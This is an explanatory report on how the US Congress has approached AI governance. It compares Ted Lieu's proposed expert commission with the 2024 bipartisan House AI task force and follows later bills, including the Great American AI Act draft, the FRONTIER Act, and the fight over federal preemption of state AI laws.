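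The design of the Warner-Rounds commission also addresses some of the weaknesses in Lieu's. Its ten voting members would be four sitting members of Congress, one chosen by each party leader in each chamber, and six outside experts. Four deputy cabinet secretaries would take part without a vote. The lawmakers could introduce the commission's recommendations themselves, while Lieu's experts would have had to find someone to do it. The co-chairs could issue subpoenas, which Lieu's commission could not have done.

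The interim report would be due seven months after enactment and the final report at 13 months. A leader could not postpone the reports by appointing members slowly, since both deadlines run from enactment and the commission could work with empty seats. The timetable is still ambitious, because the commission would have to estimate within seven months how AI will change employment over five and ten years in each of roughly a thousand industries.

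The bill drops the even split between the parties. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker would each choose three voting members, and the two minority leaders would each choose two. When one party controls both chambers, its leaders would pick six of the ten. The bill calls for "consensus" recommendations but lets the commission adopt them by a simple majority, so the majority's appointees could outvote the others. It also exempts the commission from the Freedom of Information Act and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, although the interim report would have to be public.

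So far this bill has not done much better than Lieu's. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It did get a House companion, which Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had chaired the House task force, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, announced in April in *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026). The House sent the companion to five committees, according to LegiScan's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), and it had gone no further by June. That month the House Science Committee approved a group of other AI bills, one of them by 33 votes to none. A narrower proposal from November 2025, for a commission on AI literacy and education, had only Democratic cosponsors and had also not moved past introduction, according to AIP's *AI for Advancing Literacy and Learning (AI for ALL) Act of 2025* (2025).

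Other groups have set up commissions without a law. House Democrats created a party commission on AI that includes Lieu, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* from Rep. Lofgren's office. It is preparing policies for a possible Democratic majority, so it does not serve the purpose of a bipartisan panel. The Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* is closer to the traditional model. Its leaders are Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker, but Congress did not ask for its advice.

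In 2023 Lieu wanted experts to advise on rules for AI developers first, but he has since proposed such rules himself. In July 2026 he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

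Zoë Baird, a former adviser to Raimondo, argued in October 2026 that Congress still needed that advice. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), she proposed a commission of congressional committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts, with six months to produce an initial report. It would consider what the federal government should do, what AI developers and users should be responsible for, how they should share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent. She reasoned that AI companies were now warning about their own products and asking for regulation, while Congress was unprepared to write it.

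Baird dealt with the problem of delay more directly than Lieu had. She wanted Congress to require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, while the commission worked on the rest.

Baird's historical example gives less reason to expect a commission to work quickly. She wrote that within six months of the attacks of 11 September 2001, a task force produced a plan for sharing intelligence, and that the 9/11 Commission later incorporated its ideas. But the task force belonged to the Markle Foundation, a private organization that Baird led, and did not need a law to begin. The 9/11 Commission took another 20 months to reach its findings. Baird wanted a new Congress to be ready to regulate AI by spring 2027, which would leave almost no time to pass a bill creating the AI commission and appoint its members before its six months of work began.

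## The 2024 House task force compared with the commission

House leaders can create a task force of members without a law. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced theirs on 20 February 2024 and named all 24 members the same day. Each leader chose 12 from the committees with a stake in AI, according to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, became the chair and Lieu the co-chair. Anna Eshoo was also a member, so the task force included two of the three original sponsors of H.R. 4223.

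Johnson and Jeffries asked the task force to explore how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI, while considering guardrails that "may be appropriate". H.R. 4223, Lieu's bill to create the commission, had called for binding regulation. A Republican Speaker could accept the task force's wording more easily because it left open whether Congress should regulate at all.

### How the task force worked

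The task force's members sat on 20 different House committees. They heard from more than 100 experts in industry, academia, government and civil society through panels and roundtables, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Some also gathered material on their own. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) noted in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* that Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked healthcare organizations for information.

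Outside experts therefore had a say, but the politicians decided what to do with their advice. One of the experts, Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups, thought civil society's contributions had improved the final report. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) includes her comments along with 14 others. The task force's report has an appendix on the group's events, which provides some of the openness that Lieu had promised for his commission but left out of the bill.

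### The report of December 2024

The task force published its report on 17 December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations (85 according to Kudrin and colleagues) in 15 chapters. The chapters range from data privacy and national security to farming. Less than three weeks remained in the 118th Congress, too little time for the members to turn their advice into law. Lieu called the report "only the first step", but the task force ended when it delivered the report, and nobody was assigned to continue the work.

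In two of its principles, the task force answered questions that Lieu had wanted the commission to study. It endorsed sectoral regulation, which leaves AI to the existing regulator of each field, such as health or finance, and it recommended giving those regulators the resources and expertise to do the work. It also recommended that Congress legislate incrementally, filling particular gaps in the law rather than trying to pass one comprehensive statute. Lieu had wanted a new agency at the start of 2023, but he put his name to this report, which favored existing regulators.

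The House task force's report was more specific than the AI roadmap that a bipartisan group of senators had published in May 2024, which critics said lacked legislative proposals. But the task force was cautious on the most disputed subjects. It did not propose legislation on most copyright questions because the courts were still hearing cases about them. It did not find enough reason to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though it did not rule out restricting them later. It put competition policy in an appendix of subjects for future exploration, and another appendix covered the difficulty of defining AI.

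The chapter on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is the clearest example of this caution. Its five findings mostly set out the choices. Congress could impose uniform rules or forbid states to regulate AI for a period. It could set a federal floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. The task force also recognized that states can tailor their laws and experiment in ways that Congress cannot. After ten months of study, the task force made only one recommendation in the chapter, which was that Congress commission a study of the federal and state rules that apply to AI in each sector.

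### Reactions to the report

Business groups and advocates of light regulation mostly liked the report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) welcomed an approach similar to the Chamber's own "sector-specific, risk-based approach". In the collection by Iyer and Hendrix, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute praised the report's incremental approach and attention to demonstrable harms. The Center for AI Policy, which worried more about the dangers of advanced AI, also called the report a critical step forward and pointed to a passage acknowledging that some AI risks are new.

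Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, thought the task force had described many harms but offered "few meaningful policy recommendations" for them, while strongly favoring faster adoption. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected to relying on regulators who act after harm has occurred, and wanted companies to build in safety during development. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty said that waiting for the courts to settle copyright would let an industry establish itself on other people's work.

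Readers drew opposite lessons from the preemption chapter. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation thought it showed the benefits of replacing a patchwork of state laws with one national framework. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union thought it showed that federal law should set minimum standards that states could build on. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that the task force "completely punts" on preemption and warned that new state laws in 2025 could make its other recommendations irrelevant. Thierer's description fits the chapter best, since the task force listed options without choosing among them, and both Castro and Venzke could find support in that list.

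### What each design gains and loses

| | The commission in H.R. 4223 | The House task force |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress, which never passed | An announcement by the Speaker and the Democratic leader |
| Members | 20 experts, ten from each party's side | 24 House members, 12 from each party |
| Who appoints | Four congressional leaders and the President | The Speaker and the Democratic leader |
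| Independence | Outsiders, though party leaders would have picked most of them | Sitting politicians who answer to voters and their parties |
| Mandate | Recommend a binding, risk-based approach to regulation | Explore how to keep the US lead and consider guardrails |
| Deadlines | Interim, final and follow-up reports on fixed dates | None in the announcement; one report after ten months |
| View on new agencies | An open question for the commissioners | Preference for existing regulators |
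| Output | Three reports to Congress and the President | One report with 89 recommendations |
| Route into law | Members of Congress would have had to take up the advice | Task force members could introduce bills themselves |

The task force's greatest advantage over the commission was that it was actually created. Johnson and Jeffries needed no vote in either chamber to set it up, and when they announced it, H.R. 4223 had been in committee for eight months. Task force members could also sponsor bills and lobby their own committees afterwards. The commission would have needed Congress to create it and then to act on its advice.

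The task force's members had to agree among themselves. They included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the best-known progressives in Congress, and conservatives such as Michael Cloud of Texas. When the report came out, Lieu said that finding consensus across party lines was "not easy", especially on a subject as complex as AI, according to the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*. Members who could not agree on preemption could simply list the options and ask for more research. They may also have sincerely believed that it was too early to choose.

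Outside experts would have had more freedom to make unpopular recommendations, because they don't run for reelection. This would have helped most on questions where experts agree and politicians are reluctant. But Castro, Venzke and Thierer, all policy specialists, disagreed about preemption as much as the politicians did. A commission with members like them, half from each party's side, might well have recommended a study too.

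The instructions for each group probably mattered as much as whether its members were experts or politicians. Lieu's commissioners would have had to give Congress a plan for binding rules even if they disagreed about state law, while the task force could complete its assignment without proposing any. Johnson and Jeffries could have asked the task force for a regulatory plan, and Lieu could have written a bill that asked experts only to explore the subject.

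The commission would also have had to revisit the subject a year after its final report. The task force left any follow-up to its former members, and how much they did depended on whether they stayed in Congress and still agreed.

### Which recommendations became law

When the report appeared, NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* said in its headline that quick action was unlikely. By February 2025, Kudrin and colleagues doubted that the report would shape Congress's actions, because the new Trump administration wanted to regulate AI lightly. President Trump had already revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order.

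Few of the recommendations have become law since. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed one enacted AI law as of 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them. The task force had warned about such images and recommended action against deepfakes, but the problem was well known, so this doesn't show that its report led to the law.

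The defense act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, is a similar case. It requires intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the performance of their AI. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* described this as one of several "very limited guardrails" in the act. The task force had recommended closer congressional oversight of AI in national security, but Congress was writing AI provisions into defense acts years before the task force existed and would probably have done so again without it.

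On 27 April 2026, 16 months after publishing the report, Lieu and Obernolte offered their own bill to carry it out. The American Leadership in AI Act combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, many of which other members had already introduced. It would expand researchers' access to shared resources, update how federal agencies buy and manage AI, pay for training programs, support whistleblowers, and raise penalties for fraud and impersonation committed with AI. The standards it promotes would be voluntary, according to a summary from Lieu's office, so even the bill closest to the task force's work would fall well short of the binding framework that Lieu wanted from his commission.

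Proposals of this kind can win nearly unanimous support in committee. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, eight unanimously and the other two with a single vote against. One was the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data through a national resource. Several others would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance. Funding seems to have been harder for members to agree on. Obernolte offered an amendment to authorize up to $100 million for a federal AI center, then withdrew it.

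This was further than H.R. 4223 ever got, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Republican leaders had not scheduled votes despite the bills' near-unanimous support in committee, even though Republicans now chaired the committees and had sponsored some of the bills.

### Lieu and Obernolte divide over a federal framework

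The task force left open whether federal law should preempt state AI laws, and Republicans later tried to settle the question. In July 2025 the Senate blocked an attempt to add preemption to Trump's tax and spending package. Supporters then tried to put it in the defense act, but negotiators left it out in December despite Trump's support, MeriTalk reported.

Obernolte wanted to combine preemption with federal rules and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, had convinced her to support a bill.

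On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. Samp, Tobey and colleagues explain in *US Federal* that developers of the most advanced models would have to report on their systems and submit to outside audits, and could face civil penalties for breaking the rules. The draft would also override certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said states could still protect children.

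Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the draft of the Great American AI Act built on the task force (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). He and Obernolte had served on the task force, but none of the draft's three Democratic supporters had. Two Democrats who had served on it, Lieu and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, came out against the draft the same day. They co-chair the House Democrats' own AI commission with Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey.

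The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy has a name like that of Lieu's proposed commission but is closer to a one-party task force. Its members consult companies, unions, academics and advocacy groups. In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), the co-chairs said that Obernolte and Trahan's draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many of the groups they had consulted did not think it could serve as a basis for productive talks.

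The co-chairs did not mention preemption, so seeing it as Lieu's main objection is only an inference, though a reasonable one. Less than six weeks earlier, he and Obernolte had agreed on more than 20 proposals, and the published summary of that package does not include overriding state law. Obernolte had made preemption the condition for a wider bill. Lieu may also have found the draft's federal rules too weak, as a safety group quoted by Roll Call did. The two objections are related because states give up more when the federal rules that replace theirs are weaker. Industry groups and unions also had objections, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) still described the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action.

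Obernolte, Trahan and the same four supporters introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only the largest developers of the most advanced models, who would have to publish information about their models, manage risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Obernolte's office calls it a "risk-based framework" with tiers of requirements. Lieu's commission was supposed to design something similar, but H.R. 4223 would have sorted AI by use, while the FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on the size of the developer. A small company's biased hiring software, for example, would fall outside the FRONTIER Act.

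The bill keeps preemption but limits it to rules on transparency, audits and the reporting of catastrophic risks. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said comments on the earlier draft had improved the bill. The House referred it to two committees, and it had gone no further by 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Lieu was addressing the most advanced systems separately through the AI Kill Switch Act, the shutdown bill he and Moran introduced in July.

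Lieu will soon have more influence over which approach the House considers. On 18 November 2026 House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest leadership position, starting in January 2027. He will set the agenda for weekly meetings and create groups to work on party policy, according to the Daily Bruin's *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair* (2026). Democrats will also take control of the House that month, as KSL's *Democrats elect historic leadership team as they prepare to take House majority* (2026) reported. Obernolte will then need the other party's help to get a bill onto the schedule, as Lieu did when he introduced H.R. 4223.

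Lieu will still face the argument over preemption under the new majority, because Trump favors overriding state AI laws and can veto a bill. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterm results could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.
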